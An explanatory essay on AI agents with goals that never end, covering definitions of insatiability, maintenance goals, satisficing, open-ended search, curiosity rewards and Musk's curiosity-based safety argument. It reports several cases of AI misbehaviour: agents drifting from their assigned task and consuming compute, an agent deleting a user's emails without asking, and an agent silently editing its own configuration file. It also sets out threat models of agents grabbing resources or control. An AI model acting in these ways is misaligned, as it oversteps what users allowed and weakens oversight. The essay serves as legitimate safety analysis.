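# Objectives that can never be completed, and the risk of insatiable AI agents

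## Unsatisfiable, unbounded and insatiable: three different properties

Designers of an AI agent have to decide whether its goal should have an end. Most engineered goals do. For example, a route planner's job is over when the car arrives. Some designers favour goals that never finish, such as endless improvement or endless curiosity. Others think an agent that can never finish is a hazard, and want AI systems that complete limited jobs and then stop. "Open-ended", "unbounded" and "insatiable" mean different things, though people on both sides tend to use them interchangeably, and an argument about one of these properties often doesn't apply to the others.

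### The basic vocabulary

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines an agent as an entity that perceives and acts, which includes people, robots, corporations and thermostats. An agent's top-level objective is what it pursues for its own sake. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls this a "final goal" and stresses that almost anything could be one, including counting the grains of sand on one island. An instrumental goal is one the agent pursues only because it helps with another goal. Money and computing power are typical instrumental goals, because they help with nearly any final goal.

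Designers often express an objective as a score, or utility, for each possible outcome. An agent rarely knows which outcome an action will have, so it compares options by expected utility, which is the average score of an option's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A plan with a 90% chance of scoring 1 and a 10% chance of scoring 0 has an expected utility of 0.9. A maximiser is an agent that picks the option with the highest expected utility. Russell traces the idea from the seventeenth-century theologian Antoine Arnauld to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in the twentieth century that any agent with suitably consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Russell calls the usual way of building AI, in which people fix the objective and the machine optimises it, the "standard model".

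Reinforcement learning is one version of that model. The agent tries actions, receives a number after each one (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. A chess program might receive +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Each game is an episode, a stretch of activity with a definite end. Other jobs have no natural end, and lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an American engineering college, call these "continuing tasks".

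The horizon is how far into the future an agent counts the results of its actions. Designers can limit it with a hard cut-off or with a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each time step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as a reward now. Discounting also puts a ceiling on the score for a job that never ends, whose rewards would otherwise add up to infinity. According to the study notes *Reinforcement Learning*, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

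### Three definitions

An objective is unsatisfiable if no attainable state of the world completes it. A state completes an objective if nothing that happens afterwards bears on that objective. *Where do goals come from?* (Rolf and Asada, 2014) defines a goal as a set of world states that an agent wants to achieve through its own actions. It excludes "improvement" from goals in the narrow sense because improvement specifies no value to reach, and so can never be achieved or end. An instruction to keep improving is therefore unsatisfiable.

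An objective is unbounded if its score has no upper limit. The everyday wording of a goal often leaves open whether it is unbounded. "Make as many paperclips as possible" ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips, n. A designer could score each outcome as n, which has no limit, or as 1 − 2^(−n), which never exceeds 1. Both rules rank outcomes in the same order, so agents maximising them would behave identically in a world without chance. When outcomes are uncertain, the agents can choose differently. Offered one paperclip for certain or a fair coin toss for ten or none, an agent that scores n compares expected scores of 1 and 5 and takes the toss. An agent with the other rule compares 0.5 with slightly less than 0.5 and takes the single paperclip.

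An insatiable agent always expects to gain something from more resources or more effort. Let V(r) be the best expected score the agent thinks it can reach with resources r. The agent is insatiable if, for every r, there is some larger amount r′ with V(r′) greater than V(r). The gain may be tiny, or even too small to outweigh the downsides of getting the extra resources, in which case the agent won't try to get them. An insatiable agent need not value resources for their own sake, only something they help it achieve.

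Insatiability is a property of the agent, while unsatisfiability and unboundedness are properties of the objective. Whether an agent is insatiable depends on what it believes, how it chooses, how far ahead it looks and what the available technology can turn resources into. A short horizon can remove insatiability, since resources that arrive too late are useless to the agent. Discounting alone may not remove it, because, as Bostrom points out, an exponential discount reduces the present weight of a far-future expansion's drawbacks as well as its benefits, so the expansion can still look worthwhile.

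A maximiser is insatiable if its score is unbounded and more resources keep raising that score without limit. The reverse does not hold, because an insatiable maximiser need not meet both conditions. Most of the other inferences people are tempted to draw between the three properties also fail.

### Six objectives compared

| Objective | Can an agent complete it? | Does the score have an upper limit? | Would a maximiser always gain from more? |
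|---|---|---|---|
| Make as many paperclips as possible | No | No, at one point per paperclip | Yes |
| Keep a room at 20 °C | No, though it can meet the goal at every moment | Yes, if the score is the share of time at 20 °C | Usually, by small amounts (spare heaters, back-up power) |
| Fill a cauldron: 1 if full, 0 if not | Yes | Yes: 1 | Yes, while it has any doubt that the cauldron is full |
| Hold wealth w, with score 1 − e^(−w) | No | Yes: 1, which no finite wealth reaches | Yes, by ever smaller amounts |
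| Understand the universe | Probably not; the words set no finishing line | Depends on the measure | Probably |
| Keep lowering a model's error | No | Yes: error cannot fall below zero | Yes, unless it reaches a floor |

Maximizing paperclips is the standard example because it has all three properties, which may be why people confuse them. Bostrom notes that the expansion of the universe will eventually carry remote regions out of reach, so the number of paperclips anyone could make is finite, even though the scoring rule has no limit. But that number is so far beyond what the Earth's resources could supply that the limit would not protect anyone living here.

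In the Disney film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom floods the workshop. *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, translates the story into an objective that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. An agent can complete this objective, and the score is bounded. But a maximiser is still insatiable, because it can always make it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. This example counts against the claim that a bounded score guarantees modest behaviour.

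The wealth score is a simplified form of a proposal in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Going from no wealth to one unit adds 0.63 to the score, and going from ten units to eleven adds about 0.00003. The gain never reaches zero, so the agent counts as insatiable, but it is close to indifferent about everything past the tenth unit. How much an agent would gain from having more is probably a better guide to what it would risk than whether it would gain at all.

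"Understand the universe" is less well defined than the other objectives because it doesn't specify a score. A count of known truths has no obvious limit, while the share of physical phenomena that the agent can explain stops at 100%. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence that valued truth above everything else would be lethal, since keeping people healthy and free is an inefficient way to produce truths. The argument works with either score, provided that more resources always yield a little more understanding and the agent keeps optimising. An agent content with some adequate level of understanding would have no such reason to take the resources people live on.

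Lowering a model's error is an objective that can be bounded but never completed. Suppose that each doubling of computing power removes a tenth of the remaining error. The error then approaches zero but never reaches it, and each doubling helps less than the one before. Real data may also contain noise that no model can predict, which would keep the error above some minimum. An agent that reached this minimum, and knew it, would gain nothing from more computing power. It could no longer follow the instruction "keep lowering the error", but it would not have completed it either.

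### Upkeep goals

The thermostat's goal looks the least alarming of the six, but it is unsatisfiable by the definition above, because a temperature reading at noon can't show whether the room will be warm at midnight. The word "unsatisfiable" is awkward here, since the agent can satisfy the goal completely at every moment but can never finish it.

Computer scientists have long had a separate category for such goals. *Agent Design Space*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, distinguishes an achievement goal, a proposition that must be true in some final state, from a maintenance goal, which must be true in every state the agent visits. A robot might have the achievement goal of bringing someone a cup of coffee and the maintenance goals of making no mess and hurting nobody. An agent drops an achievement goal once it succeeds but keeps a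 maintenance goal. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) gives the example of a thermostat, which keeps the temperature within an acceptable interval. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction between "invariant" and "transient" goals and treats them as complementary, because invariant goals prevent bad outcomes but don't ensure progress, while transient goals ensure progress but don't rule out bad outcomes. On this view, a self-driving car needs endless goals, such as not hitting anyone, to be safe at all.

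So the lack of an end cannot alone explain why people worry. Upkeep and perpetual improvement both go on forever, but an upkeep goal can be met for a while. A thermostat, for example, has nothing to do much of the time because the room is already at the right temperature. An agent whose goal is perpetual improvement always has more to do, since there is a higher level to aim for whatever level it has reached.

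How much an agent does to meet a maintenance goal depends a good deal on how far ahead it looks. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) separates reactive maintenance goals, which the agent restores after a violation, from proactive ones, where the agent avoids situations that would lead to a violation. A robot with a reactive goal refuels when its fuel drops below a threshold. A household thermostat set to 20 °C is also reactive, and it heats when the room is cold without looking ahead at all. A maximiser that has the same target but plans decades ahead has reason to hold spare parts, fuel and some control over who touches the dial, because the boiler might fail, the power might go out or somebody might turn the dial down. The longer horizon makes the agent insatiable without changing its goal or the ceiling on its score.

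If Anyone Builds It's *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* argues that an AI that wants to defend even one thing until the end of time will prefer to spend the universe's resources on defences against even very remote threats. The same page discusses the human need for oxygen, which looks like a counterexample. A diver with a broken air supply will fight to reach the surface, then breathe normally and stop thinking about air, and few people hoard oxygen canisters at home. Breathing is a lifelong upkeep goal that people satisfy using few resources, perhaps partly because they ignore very small risks of running out, which a strict maximiser with spare resources would not.

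Yudkowsky and Soares have a further reason for doubting that an AI would be as easy to satisfy as a diver. An agent with many preferences is satiable only if all of them are. If it has a satiable need for oxygen and an insatiable wish to improve the world, its preferences as a whole are insatiable. This seems right by definition, since a sum can always rise if one of its terms can. But it leaves open how much weight the insatiable preference carries, and so how far the agent would go to pursue it.

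### The rival designs

Designers who distrust endless objectives have suggested three main replacements, each of which changes a different part of the agent:

- A satisficing agent accepts any option whose expected score reaches a set threshold, like the robot in *Designing Agents*, from the same textbook, that has to take out three items of trash instead of as much as it can.
- A bounded design keeps the maximiser and gives it a score with an upper limit, preferably one that a modest amount of resources nearly reaches.
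- A task-completing agent works only on goals that, in the definition of Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, it can satisfy as fully as possible in a limited space and time with limited effort.

Supporters of these designs expect an agent that needs little to be easier to live with. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, makes a related argument that some unintended preferences take very little to satisfy, and that refusing to satisfy them needlessly sets the AI against its developers. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that satiability would be enough. They argue that an agent might need a whole solar system before it was satisfied, and that it would start with the Earth. The disagreement is over which property, if any, makes an agent dangerous: having an objective that can never be completed,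 having a score with no upper limit, or always gaining from more.

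## The case for goals that are never finished

People who favour endless objectives make four arguments. An agent that has finished its goal may go idle or do something unpredictable. A fixed end state preserves its designer's mistakes. A fixed target can lead a search into a dead end. And on one prominent view, superhuman ability depends on an endless supply of new discoveries.

A process can be endless even if every agent in it has a finite job. A university can go on doing research for centuries, though each experiment ends within months or years. So even if research or learning should never stop, it doesn't follow that any agent should have an objective it can never complete.

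### After the goal is met

The argument about idleness assumes that the agent acts only because of its top-level objective, that this objective gives no guidance once the agent has met it, and that nothing else in the design provides any. Suppose an agent scores 1 for delivering a parcel and is certain that it has delivered it. Every later action has the same expected score, so the objective gives the agent no reason to prefer parking the van to crashing it. Its next action depends on how its program breaks ties.

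The last premise is the weak one, because a designer can specify what happens next. Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool, Claude Code, describes a setting that gives the agent a goal with a checkable end condition, such as getting every test to pass. A small model checks after each turn whether the agent has met the condition, and the agent takes another turn if it hasn't. The goal clears once the condition is met or the checking model judges that it can't be met, and an agent that then sits idle is doing what its user wanted.

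Agents also stall halfway through long jobs, writing a summary and waiting for a reply while the user is asleep. This wastes time, but a queue of finite jobs would solve the problem as well as an endless goal would.

### Locking in the designer's mistakes

Designers often misjudge what they want. If a powerful agent brings about the exact end state they described and then keeps it in place, the mistake becomes permanent. A goal that sets only a general direction seems to leave more room for correction.

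David Shapiro, an independent researcher who writes about language models, has proposed three such directions, called "heuristic imperatives". GATO Framework's *Heuristic Imperatives* lists them as reducing suffering, increasing prosperity and increasing understanding in the universe. It describes them as intrinsic motivations, much like human psychological needs, which an autonomous AI should balance against one another. A forum post, *What is a heuristic imperative?*, says they were previously called "core objective functions".

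Neither text discusses whether an AI could complete the imperatives. The publisher's description of Shapiro's book, *Benevolent by Design* (2022), comes closest, calling for an AI that "continues to abide by those principles forever", but a permanent commitment is different from a goal that can never be completed. Judging by their wording, the imperatives can never be fully satisfied, like any instruction to keep improving, though Shapiro doesn't claim this there. "Reduce suffering" is a partial exception because suffering can't fall below zero. It would be zero in a universe with nobody in it, but the other two imperatives count against that outcome.

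Critics on the forum mostly complained that the terms are vague. One pointed out that every politician could agree with "reduce suffering" and "increase prosperity" and still do nothing. For the lock-in argument, permanence is a bigger problem than vagueness, because an AI that follows the same three principles forever would also preserve any mistakes in them.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) make a more careful version of the argument in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. Evolution rewarded humans only for surviving and reproducing, but humans came to question those drives, invent birth control and pursue justice and art. They argue that nearly everything of moral worth came from outgrowing the original incentive. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser, by contrast, could understand that its objective was trivial and still pursue it.

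This is a case for agents that can revise their goals, which is different from having goals that never end. "Make as many paperclips as possible" has no end state, and it locks in its designer's mistake as firmly as any goal could. Finite jobs arguably do better here, since the designer can reconsider before assigning the next one. An agent that outgrows its incentives also doesn't necessarily arrive at better ones. Ecoffet and colleagues treat that as an open question, which may depend on whether there are objective moral truths for a reasoning agent to find.

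### When the target misleads the search

Experiments support the argument about search. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who study evolutionary algorithms, observe that the steps towards an ambitious result often look nothing like it. In those cases, a search that keeps only the candidates most similar to its target will throw away the steps it needs. Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the target and keeps candidates that behave differently from earlier ones.

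They tested it on simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm bred new networks from the highest-scoring ones. In one condition a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the exit. In the novelty condition its score was the average distance from its finishing point to the k nearest finishing points of other robots, past and present:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

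The mazes had dead ends close to the exit. A search that rewards closeness to the exit fills these dead ends with robots and gets stuck, because every route out starts by moving away from the exit. Novelty search gives robots in a crowded dead end low scores, so it moves on. The researchers also ran the algorithm with random scores as a check.

| Maze | Rewarding closeness to the exit | Rewarding novelty | Random scores |
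|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not tested |

Even on the medium maze, novelty search needed about a third as many robots as aiming for the exit did, an average of 18,274 against 56,334. On the hard maze, aiming for the exit did no better than chance. The last row shows how much novelty search depends on the maze. With two walls missing, a robot could finish somewhere new just by wandering into the empty space outside, so novelty stopped being a useful guide.

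The experiment supports searching without a fixed target, at least where the obvious measure of progress is deceptive, but it doesn't support giving an agent an endless goal. Each robot had a fixed time in the maze, and none had novelty as an objective, because the algorithm used the novelty score only to choose which networks to breed from. Lehman and Stanley also had a finite goal, since they checked whether each robot had reached the exit and ended the run when one did.

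### Endless novelty and superhuman ability

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious argument for goals that are never finished in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. By definition, a superhuman AI must do a wide range of tasks better than any human can. Researchers probably can't collect a dataset in advance that teaches this, because it depends on discoveries nobody has made yet. So the system has to produce new knowledge itself, by forming hypotheses, testing them and building on the results.

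Under one definition, a system is open-ended for a given observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items.

- **Novelty:** for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). Something harder to predict is always on its way.
- **Learnability:** for every T, and all t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more of the past always helps.

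They illustrate this with a student who reads another laboratory's papers in order. Suppose that after reading paper t, the student predicts paper T with an error of T − t. After five papers, the error is 15 for paper 20 and 16 for paper 21, and it keeps rising for later papers, so the papers are novel. Reading five more cuts the error for paper 20 from 15 to 10, so they are also learnable. A television showing static is not novel, because a viewer who has learned that it is random noise has nothing more to discover. A television that keeps switching arbitrarily between unrelated channels is not learnable, because past channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

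The argument supports a weaker claim than the paper's title, because superhuman ability may require a great deal of novelty but not an infinite amount. An AI could make enough discoveries to surpass every human at a wide range of tasks and then level off. Hughes and colleagues allow for systems that are open-ended only for a while, such as AdA, an agent trained on 25 billion possible task variants in a simulated world. AdA's novelty began to plateau after about a month.

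Their definition also applies to a system and its products, regardless of any agent's goal. One of their main examples is AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players. Each game it played had a last move and a winner, but its training produced an endless series of ever stronger strategies. Repeatedly pursuing a finite goal with a bounded score against an improving opponent was enough to produce that series.

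### Why unbounded reward is not enough

In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) argue that novelty and learnability do not fully define open-ended learning, because an agent might keep producing novel, learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They propose measuring the useful information that an agent needs for each level of reward.

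The setting is the bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. The "bit-equivalent" of a reward level is the least information about the environment that an agent needs, on average, to choose an action with that expected reward. In symbols, B(ρ) is the minimum of I(θ; A), the information that the chosen action A carries about the unknown facts θ, over all ways of choosing A that earn at least ρ on average. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make its average bit-equivalent grow in proportion to time.

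Unbounded reward doesn't guarantee this. In an endless row of levers where lever n is known to pay n coins, the reward has no limit, but there is nothing to learn, so the bit-equivalent is always zero. Zhu and Van Roy prove that in standard problems with infinitely many levers, whose values are unknown and independent, the average bit-equivalent after T rounds is at most log T, which is about 20 bits after a million rounds.

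For contrast, Zhu and Van Roy construct an "insatiable" bandit, which amounts to an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. The agent turns on as many as it likes, and its reward is the sum of their values plus some noise. Only about one switch in six is worth turning on, and turning on an untested one loses a point on average. An agent that knew the first m switches exactly could earn about 0.083 × m points, so to earn more it has to learn about more switches. The environment is still open-ended when Zhu and Van Roy change the rewards so that each is either 0 or 1, which shows that endless learning is compatible with a bounded score.

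An agent here can keep learning forever by pursuing a series of finite targets, each covering more switches than the last. Thompson sampling, a standard method in which the agent draws a guess from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true, fails when applied to all the switches at once. Limiting the agent to a fixed number of switches caps what it can usefully learn. The proof that growing targets work covers only bandits, and the designer has to supply the schedule of targets, so the result is far from a method for building general AI.

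### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a small program called autoresearch, which has a language-model agent run machine-learning experiments by itself. According to VentureBeat, Karpathy said the goal was to make "the fastest research progress indefinitely and without any of your own involvement". The agent edits a file of training code for a small language model, trains the model for about five minutes and checks how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. The agent keeps the change if the result improves and otherwise undoes it.

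Karpathy's written instructions forbid the agent from asking whether to continue. Verdent quotes a passage telling the agent to "continue working indefinitely until you are manually stopped". Fortune (2026) reported that the instructions also cover when the agent should stop looping and report back, which seems to conflict with that passage. The limits on each run are clearer. Training stops after a fixed time, and the agent may not edit the file that handles the data and the scoring.

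The loop has produced real improvements, with signs of diminishing returns. ModelsLab, a company that sells access to AI models, reports that the agent kept 15 of the 83 changes it tried in its first session. Over two days and about 700 experiments, it kept roughly 20 changes, which together cut the time to train a model to the quality of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by 11%. A human was still involved between rounds. Karpathy rewrote the instructions to point the agent to another project for ideas, and a second round then cut the time from 1.8 hours to 1.65.

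More hardware makes the loop faster. When SkyPilot gave the agent 16 graphics processors, it submitted about 910 experiments in eight hours. In a larger, similar trial, Prime Intellect had agents look for ways to train a model in fewer steps. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 processor-hours, they had beaten the human record by 2%, with 2,930 steps against 2,990. Fortune reports that some critics see autoresearch as little more than AutoML, an older family of methods for tuning models automatically.

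An agent told to keep going can still drift from its task. Cerebras' *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating* describes an agent that was supposed to reduce memory use overnight but instead used twelve hours of computing to investigate how few of a model's weights are necessary. The concern that an agent will behave unpredictably after finishing its task probably applies to agents that are still working too.

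The never-stop instruction may contribute little to the results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the loop's success to its single, unambiguous score, and says the short time limit reduces how much any one failure wastes. Other research systems keep the work going without telling any agent to work forever. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), each agent session ends when it reaches a cap on tool use, and the next agent continues from the recorded results. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) ends its turn as soon as it has submitted an experiment, and resumes when the experiment is done.

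Dividing the work into finite jobs doesn't limit the resources the whole system uses, however. If the outer loop can buy more computing power whenever that improves results, the system may act like an insatiable agent even though none of its parts is one, so the loop needs a limit too. *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI systems that improve other AI systems, sets a total budget. When the budget runs out, the agent can do nothing more that would add to its spending, and any training still in progress stops.

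### The safety objections

Ecoffet and colleagues are sympathetic to open-ended search, but they think it is harder to control than ordinary training. They distinguish between what the experimenter wants, the pressure the search applies, and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary training, the designer turns the desired outcome directly into a score. In open-ended search, the pressure is more of a guess about what will produce interesting results. What agents pursue can also differ from what the pressure selects for. Evolution, for example, selected for survival and reproduction, and humans ended up with a hunger that now contributes to obesity. Finite jobs are therefore less reassuring, because a search may produce agents with endless goals that nobody assigned to them.

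The evidence on whether people can steer such processes is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest failed to control it and did great ecological damage. Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations and mostly call for experiments, such as repeating the same search to see how much the outcomes differ.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, derive a risk from the definition of novelty. If a system will always eventually produce something harder to predict, passing a safety check today doesn't show that its later outputs will be safe. They also argue that a designer cannot maximise speed, novelty and safety at once.

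But a system can be hard to predict without being harmful. AlphaGo's moves surprised experts, but a bad move could only lose a game of Go. Sheth and colleagues themselves note that misalignment doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone. Much depends on what the system can affect, and several of their proposals address this, including sandboxes, limits on real-world actions and caps on how complex each new product may be.

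Their real-world examples vary in relevance. In one, an agent built with the OpenClaw software began deleting a user's emails after it lost an earlier instruction to ask first. Sorting an inbox is a finite job, so this is better evidence of unreliable memory than of the danger of endless goals. In another, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. This example is closer to the worry because the agent was altering the text meant to guide it.

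Some researchers expect groups of agents to settle into cooperation without outside control, but Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last outside it. Others value open-ended search as a way to find weaknesses in AI models and make them more robust. Sheth and colleagues accept this, but point out that the same search can produce failures nobody has tested for. They also respond to the complaint that caution will slow down useful discoveries, saying that they don't want broad limits on development and that finding risks early makes regulators less likely to overreact.

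Hughes and colleagues answer differently, by including human understanding in their definition of open-endedness. A system whose products become too complex for people to learn from is no longer open-ended for human observers, so designers who want open-endedness have a good reason to keep the system understandable. But the definition does not make a system stop when people can no longer follow it, and the system's output might remain novel and learnable to a machine with a better memory than ours long after it stopped being so for us.

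## Curiosity as a final goal

A designer could make the search for knowledge an agent's top-level objective, although a system can also keep making discoveries without any agent wanting them. Elon Musk argues that an AI that wants above all to understand the universe would be safe for people. The designer's choice among the standard definitions of curiosity determines whether such an agent could ever know enough.

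Most researchers use curiosity as a means to another goal. An agent searching a maze may get no reward until it reaches the exit, so designers add an intrinsic reward, which the agent generates itself, for example when it encounters something new. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) defines the reward at each step as r = rᵉ + β × rⁱ, where rᵉ comes from the environment, rⁱ is the intrinsic reward and β sets the weight given to curiosity. Curiosity becomes a final goal when the designer removes rᵉ. Such agents can still learn useful skills, and those in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) learned to play many Atari games.

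### Error, progress and information

The simplest definition of curiosity rewards prediction error. The agent predicts its next observation, and its reward is the squared error, rⁱ = ‖o − ô‖², where o is the observation and ô the prediction. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, dates this design to 1990 and says it relied on the optimistic assumption that the agent's predictions will improve wherever its errors are large.

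Training can't remove prediction errors that come from noise. An agent rewarded for its prediction errors can therefore keep earning reward by watching static on a television, because it can never predict the next frame. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a grid world in which half the cells show 200 new random pixels, each 0 or 1, on every visit. The agent's best prediction is 0.5 for every pixel, which leaves an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, however long it trains.

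Later designs reward improvement instead of error. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes this as a move from "what surprises the agent" to "what the agent is coming to understand". In Schmidhuber's version, the agent stores everything it has observed and looks for ever shorter programs that reproduce the record. If C is the length of a program in bits, then

rⁱ = C(old program) − C(new program),

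with both programs reproducing the same record. Newton's law of gravity takes only a few symbols to write down, and anyone who knows it can describe a great many falling apples in far fewer bits. A dark room soon earns the agent nothing because the record of it is already as short as it can be. Static earns nothing either, since no program shortens it. Schmidhuber thinks the same principle explains why people enjoy jokes, art and learning to juggle.

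What looks like noise depends on the learner. An agent that only counts how often digits follow one another would find no pattern in the digits of π, though a short program generates them. Progress is also hard to measure. Hou and colleagues train a second network to estimate how large the error would have been before the latest round of learning, and reward the difference between that estimate and the current error. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, this reward is zero exactly when the agent has learned nothing. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) argues that researchers haven't settled what counts as progress, and treats prediction error, its change over time and the paper's own new measure as proxies for it.

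Knowledge-seeking agents are the most mathematical version of curiosity as a final goal. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* proposed an agent with no teacher, whose goal is to explore its world entirely. Such an agent starts with a set of possible worlds, assigns each a probability, and updates the probabilities after every observation. One early design rewards improbable observations, with rⁱ = −log ξ(e), where ξ(e) is the probability the agent gave to observation e. This works well in a world without chance, because an observation can only be improbable if the agent doesn't yet know which world it is in. In a world with chance, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter's *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* found that such an agent gets "hooked on noise", since random observations stay improbable however much the agent learns.

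*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) avoids this by rewarding information gain, the fall in the agent's uncertainty about which world is real. The usual measure of that uncertainty is entropy. If w(ν) is the probability of world ν, the entropy is the sum of −w(ν) × log₂ w(ν) over all the worlds on the list. Eight equally likely worlds have an entropy of 3 bits. An observation that rules out four of them lowers the entropy to 2 bits, so the agent earns a reward of 1. The agent earns nothing from watching static once all the remaining worlds predict it equally well.

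These agents are idealised. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) proves that a program can converge on a nearly optimal way of seeking knowledge, but the program may never be able to determine that it has done so.

### When there is nothing left to learn

| What earns reward | Does static keep earning it? | Is there a limit on the lifetime total? |
|---|---|---|
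| Prediction error | Yes | Not where there is noise |
| Improbable observations | Yes | Not where there is noise |
| Information gain | No | Yes, the agent's initial entropy, if that is finite |
| Compression progress | No | No fixed limit, but the reward stops if new patterns stop |

The limit on information gain follows from adding up the rewards. Each one is the entropy before an observation minus the entropy after it, so everything cancels except the first and last terms:

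total reward = entropy at the start − entropy at the end.

Entropy can't fall below zero, so the total reward can't exceed the entropy at the start. The agent with eight possible worlds can earn at most 3 bits in its whole life. A misleading observation may temporarily make it less certain and give it a negative reward, but that doesn't change the total.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, measure information slightly differently, by how far each observation moves the agent's beliefs. The total for a single run can then exceed the limit, although the expected total can't. Their agent, Inq, pursues outside reward but sometimes explores, and is more likely to do so the more it expects to learn. They prove that its probability of exploring falls towards zero, because there is only a finite amount to learn.

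Aslanides and colleagues simulated knowledge-seeking agents in a maze. The agents knew the maze's layout but not the location of a dispenser that works three times in four. Once the agent rewarded for information gain had found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn and wandered at random. The two agents rewarded for improbable observations stayed beside the dispenser, because its output was the only thing they still couldn't predict. If ξ(e) is the probability an agent assigned to what it observed, one of these agents had the reward −ξ(e), which always lies between −1 and 0, and the other had −log ξ(e), which has no upper limit. Both stayed, so limiting the reward for each step doesn't prevent an attraction to noise.

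The entropy limit constrains the agent only if its initial entropy is finite. Cohen and colleagues had to adjust their agent's starting probabilities to make sure it was. Even a coin of unknown bias can make initial entropy infinite, because the bias might be any number between 0 and 1. The agent learns roughly one more bit each time the number of tosses quadruples, without end. The endless row of switches in Zhu and Van Roy's bandit has the same effect.

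A finite limit can also be too large to protect people. An agent with one independent yes-or-no question to answer about every atom in the Earth would have roughly 10⁵⁰ bits to collect. The number of paperclips that could be made from the reachable universe is also finite, and that limit would offer about as little protection.

Compression progress has no fixed limit because the agent can save only as many bits as it has recorded, and it can always record more. A law of gravity, for example, saves more bits after a million falling apples than after a thousand. Once the agent has the right law, though, further apples add little to the record and leave little to save. Its reward continues only as long as it finds or creates new patterns.

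### Musk's argument for curiosity

Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023 with the stated purpose of understanding the universe. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, reports Musk's view that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". The argument has one premise that Musk left unstated, the third below:

1. A maximally curious AI wants to understand the universe.
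2. Humanity is more interesting than its absence. Musk said that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined are probably less interesting.
3. An AI that wants to understand the universe will preserve whatever it finds interesting.
4. So the AI will preserve humanity.

Musk preferred making an AI curious to giving it explicit moral rules, partly because someone would have to decide whose morality to use, and partly because of the "Waluigi effect", the idea that training an AI towards one character makes it easy to flip into the opposite one. Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism and it had not become a Nazi. He added that if the effect were real, a curious AI could also flip, into one that preferred boring moon dust to interesting cities.

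Musk gave a longer version in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He argued that an AI can't understand the universe unless it exists, so it should want intelligence to last, grow and take many forms. It should also want to know where humanity is heading. If it killed everyone, he said, it would gain very little, perhaps a few more robots much like the ones it already had, and would lose all the information that humanity holds.

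The new argument for preserving humanity rests on a comparison of benefits and drawbacks, while the 2023 version relied mainly on humanity being interesting. It also contains less assurance for people. Musk said humans won't control something vastly more intelligent than they are, and that the aim is to spread consciousness and intelligence in general, with humans "along for the ride". He also said there are "only probabilities" about whether xAI's model, Grok, would adhere to the mission.

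### More interesting than what?

Few people would dispute Musk's usual claim that humanity is more interesting than rocks, but an AI that maximises interest would compare humanity with the most interesting thing it could make from the same resources. Patel asked why such an AI wouldn't prefer whatever it could turn people into. Alexander asked whether humans are more interesting than sentient lizard-people, and suspected that an AI would find the lizard-people more appealing after studying human flourishing for a thousand years.

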